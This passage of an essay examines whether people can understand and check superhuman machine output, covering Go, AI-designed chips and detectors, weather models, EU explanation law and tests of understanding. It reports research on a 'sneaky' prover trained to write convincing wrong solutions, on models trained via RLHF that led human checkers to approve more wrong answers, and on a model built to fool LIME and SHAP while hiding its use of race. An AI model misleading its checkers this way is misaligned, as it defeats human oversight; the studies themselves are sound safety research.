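Players could have achieved much of this by memorising the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues tested that explanation. About 60% of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these had improved too. Moves well into the game had also improved, even though 99% of games had diverged from every earlier game by move 21. So had moves made just after an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred line. Novelty still rose when they added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the record, so that human moves copied from those games no longer counted as new.

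These tests make pure memorisation implausible, but they do not rule out looser copying. A move can differ from KataGo's first choice and still be one that another program recommended. A player might also pick up a habit from the programs, such as invading a corner early, and apply it in new positions without knowing why it works.

An earlier study, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), gives a better idea of *how* the players learnt. It makes use of the year and a half between when professionals first saw AlphaGo's moves and when they could use a program of that kind themselves. AlphaGo's published games contained only its moves. Leela Zero, an open-source program released in October 2017, also showed its candidate moves, its estimate of each one's chance of winning and how it predicted the game would continue.

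The researchers analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals. On average, a human move left the player with a 3.5 percentage point lower chance of winning than the program's choice. This gap barely narrowed after AlphaGo's victory but narrowed markedly after the release of Leela Zero. Players improved in their first 50 moves of a game, but showed no clear improvement later, when positions are more varied and harder to study in advance. Players on compulsory military service, who had little access to the programs, showed almost no improvement at any time.

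Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people need to see an AI's reasoning as well as its actions, but "reasoning" overstates what Leela Zero showed players, which was a list of win percentages and likely continuations. A program can report that one move wins 4% more often than another without explaining why. Leela Zero also let players ask about any position, try their own ideas and get immediate answers as often as they liked. AlphaGo's published games allowed none of this, so practice may have mattered as much as the extra information. The soldiers make a useful comparison group, but they also had less time for Go and played in at most one tournament a month.

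Other evidence suggests that players did copy some openings. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examines the standard sequences that players use in the corners of the board, defined by their first eight moves. Before 2017, the four most popular sequences made up between 8% and 13% of those played each year. Their share then rose to as much as 37%. One sequence that professionals had almost never played rose to 18.7% of the total. This is compatible with the rise in novelty, because a game can begin with a popular sequence in one corner and still become unique soon after. Players also spent less time on the standard sequences and more on later stages, as one would expect if they had prepared the openings at home.

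The strongest players changed most. By 2021 the ten most popular sequences made up 66.8% of the sequences begun by players in the top tenth of the rankings and 52.6% of those begun by players in the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that because AI does not explain its moves, only very skilled players can work out what the moves are for. This is plausible, since a standard sequence is of little use to someone who doesn't know how to continue from it. But top players may also have had more time and better equipment, and their rankings depend on winning, so they had good reason to adopt a successful opening even if they didn't understand it.

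The improvement was limited. According to the review *Computers and chess masters*, one study found that the quality of professionals' moves rose by about two percentage points and levelled off in less than two years, with larger gains for younger players. The programs remain far ahead. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has exceeded an Elo rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a self-taught successor to AlphaGo, reached 5,185. At that gap, the best human could expect to win about one game in 1,600. Some of the gap comes from calculation, which people could understand but not match at the board. The studies of Go do not separate this from ideas that players have failed to learn.

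Go and chess are also unusually easy to learn from a machine, because the program can score any idea a student tries. A mathematician studying a Lean proof can check whether a changed step is still valid, but the checker can't assess whether the step is important or the definition is good. Success in games is therefore good evidence that people can learn from a superhuman system when they get quick, accurate feedback, but weaker evidence that they can do so in subjects without it.

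### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learnt from puzzles, so nobody had to put AlphaZero's concepts into words. Schut and colleagues note that any description would borrow from existing ideas, and that a truly new concept may need a new term. Been Kim, one of those colleagues, developed this suggestion with two other researchers in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025). They argue that humans and machines have different concepts, and that people should coin *neologisms*, or new words, for the ones they do not share. These words would name human concepts for machines to learn as well as machine concepts for people to learn.

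A useful word is neither too specific nor too general. A word for one chess position would almost never come up, and a word for "good move" would not help anyone choose a move. "Fork", the chess term for attacking two pieces at once, is about right. A beginner can learn it from a few examples and then use it in thousands of positions.

As a demonstration, Hewitt and colleagues created one word that controls the length of a language model's answers and another that makes the answers more varied. People already understand length and variety, so these words gave them better control over a model without teaching them a new concept. To support the more ambitious half of the proposal, researchers would have to name a concept that only the machine had, teach people the word, and find that they could then do something they could not do before. The AlphaZero study came close to this, but it did not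 give people a new word for what they learned.

Mathematicians already work much as the proposal recommends. Bessis says his most useful contribution to a classical problem was a definition, which gives a new word an exact meaning. But a word helps only people who have learnt what it refers to. If a concept were beyond human minds, naming it would let people talk about it, as a person born blind can talk about red, and perhaps ask a machine to use it, but they would still not have the concept.

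### Training a model to be easy to check

Another approach is to reward the machine for writing legibly, an incentive that Gamburd found missing from the training of mathematical AI systems. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI had already tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained a language model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a smaller, weaker model could check.

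The larger model, called the *prover*, has to write solutions that convince the smaller model, called the *verifier*. The solutions must be correct when the prover is in its *helpful* role and incorrect when it is in its *sneaky* role. Suppose the problem is to find how many sweets Ann has left if she starts with 24, gives a quarter of them to Ben and then gives a third of the rest to Cara. A helpful prover would write that Ann has 18 left after the first gift and 12 after the second. A sneaky prover might write that a quarter of 24 is 6 and a third of 24 is 8, which leaves 10. The sneaky solution reads just as smoothly, and a careless checker would miss that Cara should get a third of 18.

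The training proceeds in rounds.

1. The researchers train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using a mixture from earlier rounds. They know the right answer to every problem.
2. They train the prover against this verifier. In each role it gets a reward for a solution that fits the role, and a larger one if the verifier finds the solution convincing.
3. They add the new solutions to the mixture and start again.

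A verifier that relies on superficial signs of quality soon receives sneaky solutions that have those signs, so it has to learn to check the steps. The helpful prover then does best by making its steps easy to follow.

Over the rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover solved more problems. Kirchner and colleagues also asked people to judge solutions in limited time. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training went on, even though training used only the small verifier's verdicts. The researchers were surprised that solutions legible to a small model were also more legible to people.

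*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* uses the term *legibility tax* for the accuracy lost when a prover is trained to write solutions that can be checked. A prover rewarded only for correct answers solved more problems, but people found its solutions hard to evaluate. The prover trained to be checkable still solved more problems than the model did before training.

People became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on, because its mistakes became subtler. A reader who does not know which role produced a solution could therefore be worse off than before. The method helps people only if developers can make sure the model they release stays in the helpful role.

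Kirchner and colleagues also distinguish legibility from explanation. A solution is legible if a reader would notice its errors, whether or not it reflects how the model found the answer. A reader can confirm that Ann has 12 sweets left without learning any new mathematics. Still, clear steps make a proof a better starting point for learning. Developers could adapt the method to research mathematics by using Lean to check whether proofs are correct and a weaker model to test whether they are easy to follow.

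The tax might then be much higher. A school problem has a solution that a child can follow, so a model gives up little by looking for it. In research, a model with this incentive might avoid any argument that the weaker model could not follow, even one based on a valuable new concept. Its proofs would be easier to read partly because they left out the ideas that people most needed to learn.

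## Designs, simulations and decisions that work without being understood

Most of what machines produce can't be proved correct, so people have to test it. Engineers build a radio chip to see whether it works, and forecasters wait for the weather to see whether a forecast was right. Understanding adds little when a test is cheap and covers every condition that matters, but many tests are expensive or incomplete, and people then need some other reason to expect the output to work.

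### Chips with no recognisable layout

Kaushik Sengupta, an electrical engineer at Princeton, designs chips for high-frequency wireless signals. At these frequencies the shape of every strip of metal affects the signal, so designers usually start from a few regular shapes they know well and adjust them. In a Princeton University article (2025), Sengupta complains that this leaves designers "limited to the human imagination".

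His group starts from the requirements instead. In the method it published in *Nature Communications* in December 2024, a patch of the chip is a grid of tiny squares, each either metal or empty. A 16-by-16 grid allows about 10⁷⁷ patterns, too many to simulate, so the researchers simulated a sample and trained a neural network to predict how any pattern would affect a signal. The network makes each prediction almost instantly, so a search program can try many patterns, keep the ones that come closest to the requirements, alter them and try again. According to Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'*, the AI takes hours to produce a design that would take people weeks.

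The patterns on the chips look random. Wireless Design Online (2025) reports that the chips often clearly outperform the best standard ones, and that engineers can design them to use less energy or to cover a very wide range of frequencies. Sengupta told The Engineer that "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better".

This slightly overstates the problem. Engineers know where every piece of metal is and can use the equations of electromagnetism to predict what it will do, but they have no short explanation for the shape. Someone who understands an ordinary antenna knows that a longer one would suit a lower frequency, but nobody can look at one of these patterns and say how to adapt it. If a customer wants a slightly different chip, the engineer has to run the search again.

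That takes only a few hours, and engineers can measure a finished chip against a fairly short list of requirements. So there is a good case here that checking is enough. The case is weaker if a chip fails in a way nobody thought to measure, because the engineer won't know which part of the pattern caused the failure.

### Detectors that physicists later explained

Trying out a new gravitational-wave detector is far more expensive. The LIGO detectors in the United States split a laser beam between two arms at right angles, each four kilometres long, and recombine the beams so that the light almost cancels out. A gravitational wave, a ripple in space from an event such as the collision of two black holes, changes the lengths of the arms by much less than the width of a proton, so a little extra light reaches the sensor. Nobody would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a new layout just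 because a program recommended it.

In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; published in *Physical Review X* in 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari used a computer to search for better detector layouts. Ten mirrors and beam splitters can form more than 100 million layouts, too many to examine one by one. The physicists therefore simulated a large grid of these components with up to 463 adjustable numbers. A mirror that lets all the light through has no effect, so the program could turn one layout into another by gradually changing the numbers. It ran 1,000 searches in parallel, replaced designs with better ones and removed parts that made no difference. The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or 170 years on a single processor.

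It found 50 designs that did better in simulation than Voyager, a proposed upgrade of LIGO, even though the physicists had first tuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each comparison. The best design for studying the aftermath of a neutron-star merger was on average 4.1 times as sensitive, so it could detect the same event from 4.1 times as far away. It would therefore cover 4.1³, or about 69, times the volume of space and should observe that many times more events. These are predictions, since nobody has built any of the detectors.

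The designs baffled the physicists at first. Rana Adhikari calls the program's output "just a mess" in Anil Ananthaswamy's *AI Comes Up with Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work.* (2025), in *Quanta Magazine*. The team took months to work out what the program was doing. In one case it had added a three-kilometre-long ring in which light circulates before reaching the sensor. The team realised that the ring probably used a method of reducing quantum noise that Russian theorists had described decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

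Krenn and colleagues explain another trick, which they found in the vast majority of the designs they examined. LIGO shines one laser at the corner where the arms meet, but these designs shine a separate laser into each arm, and light leaves the corner through two exits. If *s* is the signal, *c* is the ordinary laser light, and the two lasers are half a wave out of step, one exit carries *s* + *c* and the other *s* − *c*. A mirror over one exit sends its light back to join the rest, so the laser light cancels and the signal adds up: (*s* + *c*) + (*s* − *c*) = 2*s*. A physicist who knows this can use the idea in a detector that the program never evaluated.

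The physicists examined several of the best designs, not all 50, so others may be harder to explain. These successes still support Deutsch's view that people can understand whatever can be explained, although the program only combined familiar components under known laws. A few months is also short compared with the years it takes to build a detector.

A search can produce designs that score well only because the test has gaps, so understanding is a useful safeguard here. Krenn and colleagues calculated each design's sensitivity at 100 frequencies, because with fewer the search often produced "pathological solutions". Presumably these did well at the tested frequencies and badly in between. A physicist who can explain why a design is sensitive has some protection against gaps that nobody has noticed yet.

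### What a weather network replaces

Weather forecasters test their models every day. A conventional forecast begins with an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere at every point on a grid. A computer uses equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to calculate the state a few minutes later, then repeats this until it reaches the day being forecast. It uses approximate rules for clouds and other things too small for the grid. No one can follow all the steps, as Humphreys observed of simulations in general, but people wrote the equations.

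A machine-learned model replaces those equations. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which Remi Lam and colleagues described in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023), takes the present weather and the weather six hours earlier at more than a million points, and predicts the weather six hours ahead. It then uses that prediction as the next starting point, repeating this 40 times to produce a ten-day forecast. The developers trained it on 39 years of past weather without programming in the laws of physics, adjusting about 37 million numbers until its predictions came close to what had happened next.

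GraphCast still relies on a physics-based model, which combines the day's measurements into the forecast's starting state and produced the reconstruction of past weather that GraphCast was trained on.

GraphCast was more accurate than the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures, such as temperature at a given height several days ahead. Ilan Price and colleagues reported in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (2024) that a later model, GenCast, beat the centre's physics-based ensemble on 97% of 1,320 measures. An ensemble is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points. In February 2025 the centre began running its own learned model every day alongside the physics-based one, and reported improvements of up to 20% on some measures.

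Forecasters discover most failures by comparing each forecast with what happened, but a good average score can hide poor forecasts of rare storms. Andrew Charlton-Perez and colleagues (2024) examined how four machine-learning models forecast Storm Ciarán, which struck north-western Europe in November 2023. All four got the storm's position and general shape right but underestimated its strongest winds, which people most needed to be warned about.

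One likely reason is that developers often train these models to minimise the average *squared* error. Suppose the wind in a town will reach either 20 or 40 metres per second, with equal probability, depending on the storm's exact path. A forecast of 40 is right half the time and otherwise wrong by 20, so its average squared error is 200. A forecast of 30 is always wrong by 10, so its average squared error is only 100. Training therefore favours a forecast of 30, a wind speed that will not occur. A forecaster who understands this can expect the weakness before seeing it in a storm. GenCast reduces the problem by producing many separate forecasts, some of which can show the stronger wind.

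### Weather without a precedent

The good record that computational reliabilism requires is weaker evidence when conditions differ from the past, which is likely to happen more often as the climate warms.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Qiang Sun and colleagues tested whether a learned model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They removed all category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones from the data, then tested the model on category 5 storms. It seriously underestimated their strength. When they removed the strong cyclones from only one ocean region, the model could forecast them there to some extent, because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. So a learned model can apply what it learned in one place to another, but may fail when a storm is stronger than any it was trained on.

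*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), by Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues, reports a similar weakness. The European Centre's physics-based model forecast record heat, cold and wind better than leading learned models did. The learned models tended to underestimate these extremes, and the further an event exceeded the old record, the more they underestimated it.

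Physics-based models have an advantage here because energy is conserved in a record storm just as in an ordinary one. The advantage is only partial, since scientists tuned their approximate rules for clouds to past weather.

Researchers can also look for evidence that a learned model has picked up some physics. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2024), Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam gave the model Pangu-Weather artificial situations, such as a steady source of heat in the tropics, for which the atmosphere's response is known from theory. The model responded realistically, which gives people some reason to trust it in new conditions. The test resembles Turing's oral examination, with the program as the candidate, but the researchers could judge its answers only because they already understood the atmosphere.

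Forecasters who run both a learned model and a physics-based one can see before the weather arrives whether the two disagree. If the learned model predicts an ordinary storm and the physics-based model predicts a record-breaking one, forecasters have to decide which to believe, and they cannot rely on a long history of accurate forecasts for ordinary storms to do so.

### What the law requires

A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, so it can't tell from its records when it was too strict. Even an accurate prediction may rely on something the bank had no right to consider. European law therefore gives people a right to an explanation.

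The most important ruling on this right is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally, and the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court decided that she was entitled to more information. Another court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to tell her.

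The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The judges held that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. They reasoned that this information is meant to help people contest such decisions, as the GDPR also allows, and that people cannot do so effectively without knowing the reasons.

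Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A company also cannot refuse to explain on the grounds that its system is too complicated. The judges suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result.

The Austrian court's appointed expert had wanted the agency to disclose much more, including the formula, the value the customer received for each factor, and other scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not require the agency to give her all of this. If a company says the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person requesting it may see.

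*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act contains a second right. It covers AI systems on a list of high-risk uses, which Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, notes includes assessing people's creditworthiness. If a decision based on such a system's output significantly affects someone, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas Article 86 can also apply when a bank employee decides after looking at a system's output. But Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this may limit its practical effect.

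Refused applicants probably cannot rely on Article 86 before December 2027. The article was not among the parts of the Act that the EU postponed in July 2026, and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that everything not postponed or already in force began to apply on 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delays until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify credit scoring and other listed uses as high-risk. Even after that date, the Act will cover a private lender's existing system only if its design changes significantly. For now, the GDPR gives applicants the more dependable right.

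### A refused loan

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with 500 small decision trees. Each tree contains seven yes-or-no questions. An applicant answers three of them, and those answers lead to one of eight numbers. The bank adds up the 500 numbers and lends to anyone who scores at least 620. A woman who applies for €8,000 scores 580, and the bank refuses.

A complete account of the model would list 3,500 questions and 4,000 numbers. She could check the bank's arithmetic by adding up the 500 numbers that apply to her, which total 580, but she would still not know what to say to the bank.

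The bank could instead run the model again with one fact changed at a time.

| Application | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted, with two missed payments on file | 580 | Refused |
| One missed payment instead of two | 622 | Approved |
| A loan of €6,000 instead of €8,000 | 626 | Approved |
| An address in a different district | 624 | Approved |

The bank tells her it refused the loan because her file shows two missed payments, and that it would have approved the loan with only one. She has a statement proving she made one of those payments on time. The bank corrects her file, her score rises to 622, and she gets the loan.

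The mistake was in her data, so studying the trees would not have revealed it. The short explanation let her predict what would happen if the file were different, and that was enough to contest the decision. Neither she nor anyone at the bank had to understand why 500 trees together give missed payments so much weight.

### Short explanations that mislead

The bank's explanation was true, but it left out that the applicant would also have got the loan if she had lived in a different district. In many cities, a person's district is a fairly good guide to their ethnicity. By choosing which changes to report, a bank can avoid saying anything false and still hide a change that might suggest discrimination.

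Short explanations can also be wrong, as Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). LIME and SHAP are popular methods that explain a model's decision by running the model on many altered versions of the case and recording how its output changes. The altered cases often look artificial, so the researchers built a model that could detect them. It used race to classify real people and a harmless factor to classify the artificial cases, and the explanations then tended to point to the harmless factor.

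Defenders of short explanations can reply that people need reasons to contest a decision, and that a full description of the model does not supply them. A reason links a fact about the applicant to the result. She can answer that the fact is false, as she did with the missed payment, or that the bank should not have considered it. An analyst would have to work out such reasons from the 4,000 numbers.

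The reasons she needs depend on what she wants to challenge. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation, quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski: "If one has a right to correction, one needs to see errors." Someone with a right not to be discriminated against needs to see which factors the lender used. BEUC wants EU guidelines to encourage companies to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to require them to give reasons if they refuse.

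This is a good reason to think that publishing the model would not be enough to protect applicants, but it does not show that they can trust the bank's summary. The Court of Justice partly addressed this problem by requiring an explanation of what the company actually did. If the Austrian agency's real assessment differed from the score it had disclosed, the agency had to explain the difference. But an applicant who sees only a summary can rarely tell whether it is accurate or what it omits.

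Somebody else therefore has to examine the full model. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that lenders and courts should use models simple enough to read, and that such models are often just as accurate with data of this kind. If the bank used a ten-line scorecard, the applicant could read all of it herself and see whether it included her district.

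With 500 trees, an investigator would have to compare many applicants who differ in little except their district. The Austrian expert's list of other people's scores could have served a similar purpose. Under the ruling, though, a regulator or court sees such material only when disclosure is disputed. A&O Shearman notes that consumer organisations have been able to bring collective claims under the AI Act since July 2026. An organisation with evidence from thousands of refused applicants might find an effect of district that no applicant could have found in their own explanation.

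## How to measure whether people understand a machine's output

The woman in the loan example showed that she understood the bank's reason by using it to get the decision changed. Readers of a machine's proof or design have usually only said whether they follow it, which is a poor measure because people often believe they understand things they cannot explain.

### Zips, snow and scientists

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday things such as zips and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants first learnt to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated their understanding of 48 items. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work. Next they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation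 and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain how something works. Psychologists call the initial overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as capital cities. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts work together. A mathematician who has often used a theorem might similarly confuse knowing how to use it with knowing why it is true.

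Trying to explain one thing can lower people's ratings of how well they understand other things, so asking for an explanation first does not fully solve the problem with self-ratings. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, tried to explain one, and rated all six again. Ratings fell for the explained device and for the other five. Because people tend to give lower ratings the second time anyway, two further experiments, with 327 and 264 people, included a comparison group that explained nothing. The effect remained, and people who had tried to explain a zip reported knowing less about how snow forms. A failed explanation seems to make people more modest in general, so a mathematician who has just struggled with one proof might underrate their understanding of another.

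Scientific training may not remove the illusion. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, notes recent views that scientists may not differ much from other people, and *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that we should take this possibility seriously. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, is more hopeful, arguing that every explanation is incomplete but that scientists can expose their own illusions by using formal models and publishing their predictions before they collect data.

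Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* that AI could make matters worse by leading science to "produce more but understand less". Scientists hope to use AI to digest the literature, stand in for data that are hard to collect, analyse huge datasets and judge papers. Messeri and Crockett think researchers who trust it with this work may overestimate how well they understand their subject. These researchers may also believe they are considering every hypothesis when they are considering only those AI tools can test, and may overlook the viewpoints that come from the tools' data and developers.

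One possible cause is that people tend to count what they can easily look up as something they know. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that this will get worse as AI makes answers easier to obtain. But Messeri and Crockett's paper is an argument and does not measure how well scientists who use AI understand their work, which would require testing what people can do.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

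According to *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021), researchers most often test whether people understand a model by asking them to predict what it will do in new circumstances. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) did this with 1,000 people in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. The more operations a model needed to reach its answer, the less accurately people could work out that answer or how a small change to the input would affect it.

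Predicting a model's output is only part of understanding it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) also tested whether people noticed a model's mistakes. In their first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. A fifth had no help. The rest saw a model's predictions, and some of them could also see its formula. The formula used either two facts about each apartment (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, but everyone with a model saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices.

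People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw no formula and thought the model used eight facts, although most people would have done better by accepting the model's price.

The last apartment tested whether people would correct a mistake by the model. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced this apartment $700,000 higher than an identical one with a single bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The apartment was fictional, so it had no true price. But people who saw the formula also made worse estimates of the selling price of a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

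A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave similar results. In a third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and the formula did no clear harm. In a fourth, with 800 people, it did harm again, but a message warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms removed the effect. People who were busy with the numbers probably did not notice how odd the apartment was.

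These experiments used members of the public and one simple model, so specialists reading a proof may behave differently. The researchers themselves could design the trap because they had studied the formula and seen that it overvalued bathrooms. Still, the same information helped people predict the model but made them worse at correcting it, so a test of understanding should measure both abilities.

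### Wrong answers that look right

Finding mistakes is harder when a machine has learnt what convinces people. Developers often train language models on human approval: people rate some answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model rates highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could check a model's answers before and after the model had this kind of training. In the study, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long text, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each computer program. For the programs, the training used two simple tests instead of human ratings.

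| Task | Reward in training | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text | Imitated verdicts on similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a text | Imitated general preferences between chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training hardly improved the models at the tasks. In the first case, people misjudged 58.5% of all answers after the training, which is worse than tossing a coin. They put in slightly more effort than before, spending 558 seconds on each program instead of 540 and writing slightly more tests for it. But the programs had become harder to read, so people relied on their few tests, and wrong programs often passed them all.

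In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems with the training. The software had cut the texts so short that they no longer contained enough information to answer about 86–88% of the questions. The model that supplied the rewards did not see the text at all, so it could reward an answer only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three set-ups, using full texts and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

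*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team, who say that developers often have to shorten texts and that real checkers have no time to read long ones either. The critics did not repeat the part of the experiment that involved people. Wen's study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading, but good evidence that people who are trying hard can approve many more wrong answers when a model has learnt to sound convincing.

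### What programmers learn when AI helps

People who study a machine's output will often ask another AI to explain it, and this may affect how much they learn. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a library of Python code that none of them had used. Half could ask for help from an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

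According to Anthropic, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large only about 1% of the time. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the group without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone.

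How people used the AI seems to have mattered a lot. Four people who left all the coding to it averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. Two who let it write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more capable programmers may have chosen better ones. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) also notes that results in such experiments vary with the design of the AI, and argues that existing data cannot show whether AI is eroding skills across the population.

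The programmers who worked without AI correctly reported learning more than those who used it. Self-reports can therefore be useful for comparing groups, even if many individuals overestimate what they know. This is also mild evidence that AI doesn't always create an illusion of understanding, since those who used it seem to have noticed that they were learning less.

In Shen and Tamkin's first trial, 35% of the people in the group meant to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite a warning. Tests of what readers understand without AI therefore need supervision.

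### Understanding a program and understanding a proof

Letovsky argued in the 1980s that software maintainers understand a program well enough to change it safely partly by recognising familiar patterns, which he called motifs. For example, a programmer who recognises that a loop through a list, always keeping the larger of two numbers, means "find the maximum" may stop thinking about the separate lines. Letovsky developed software that searched a program for motifs from a library and replaced each one with its name, in the hope that the shorter program would be easier to understand.

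Letovsky now suggests judging a proof by its length relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems. A proof that relies on modular forms may be short for someone who already knows them and extremely long for someone who has to learn them first. This measure suits the Riemann proof well, since much of its original code was established theory. He adds that an AI can make a proof longer than necessary by repeating similar arguments instead of introducing a definition that covers them all.

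He acknowledges that length may not be the only criterion, and the dense, compact edition of the Riemann proof shows why. Understanding also depends on the reader, which length doesn't capture, so a test has to specify what its readers already know.

Letovsky and Soloway (1986), in *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, warn that maintainers who rely only on local clues can misunderstand a program, because the lines that carry out one plan may be far apart. Similarly, a proof may introduce an assumption on page 3 that becomes important only on page 90. Hamami and Morris (2023), in *Understanding in Mathematics*, hold that understanding a proof means rationally reconstructing the plan behind it. If they are right, an examiner should ask what a step is for as well as whether it is correct.

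A programmer can run a program and watch what it does, while the conclusion of a proof is known from the start. As a partial substitute for running a program, a reader can change the theorem slightly, try to adapt the proof and see whether Lean accepts the result. If the reader uses AI to do this, though, the exercise may only test the AI.

### Changing a proof to test its reader

The step that Mertens simplified in the proof of the prime number theorem is short enough to illustrate good examination questions. He used a product of zeta values with powers 3, 4 and 1. This product rules out a zero because 3 + 4 cos θ + cos 2θ is never negative, and because a zero would make the product shrink to 0, since 4 is greater than 3.

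An examiner can change the powers and ask whether the argument still works.

| Powers | Is the expression never negative? | Would a zero make the product shrink to nothing? | Does the argument work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4, 5, 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4, 4, 1 | Yes | Not necessarily | No |
| 2, 3, 1 | No | Yes | No |

With powers 4, 5 and 1, the expression equals (1 + cos θ)(3 + 2 cos θ), and neither factor can be negative. With 2, 3 and 1, it equals (1 + cos θ)(1 + 2 cos θ), which is negative when cos θ is −¾. Someone who knows what each power is for could answer these questions in a few minutes, while someone who has only memorised the original argument would struggle.

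### A protocol for the Riemann proof

The following protocol is only an illustration of how someone could run the inverse Turing test. The numbers in it are arbitrary.

1. **Readers.** Forty number theorists who have not worked on the proof take part. A random half study it, while the other half study only the statement of the theorem and the standard background.
2. **Time and tools.** Everyone has three months and can use any tools, including AI tutors. They could also use software like that of Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026), who link written proofs to formal versions in *Explorable Proofs*.
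3. **Planted errors.** In a supervised room without AI, each reader judges whether 20 statements about the proof's steps are true or false. The examiners toss a coin for each statement to decide whether to plant an error in it.
4. **New cases.** The readers predict whether parts of the argument would survive specified changes, as in the example with the powers, and give their reasons.
5. **Teach-back.** Each reader spends a week teaching the material to a colleague, who then judges 20 new statements under the same conditions.

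The second group is necessary because a good number theorist may spot some false statements without seeing the proof. If this group averages 13 out of 20, an average of 14 in the first group is only weak evidence that its members understood the proof.

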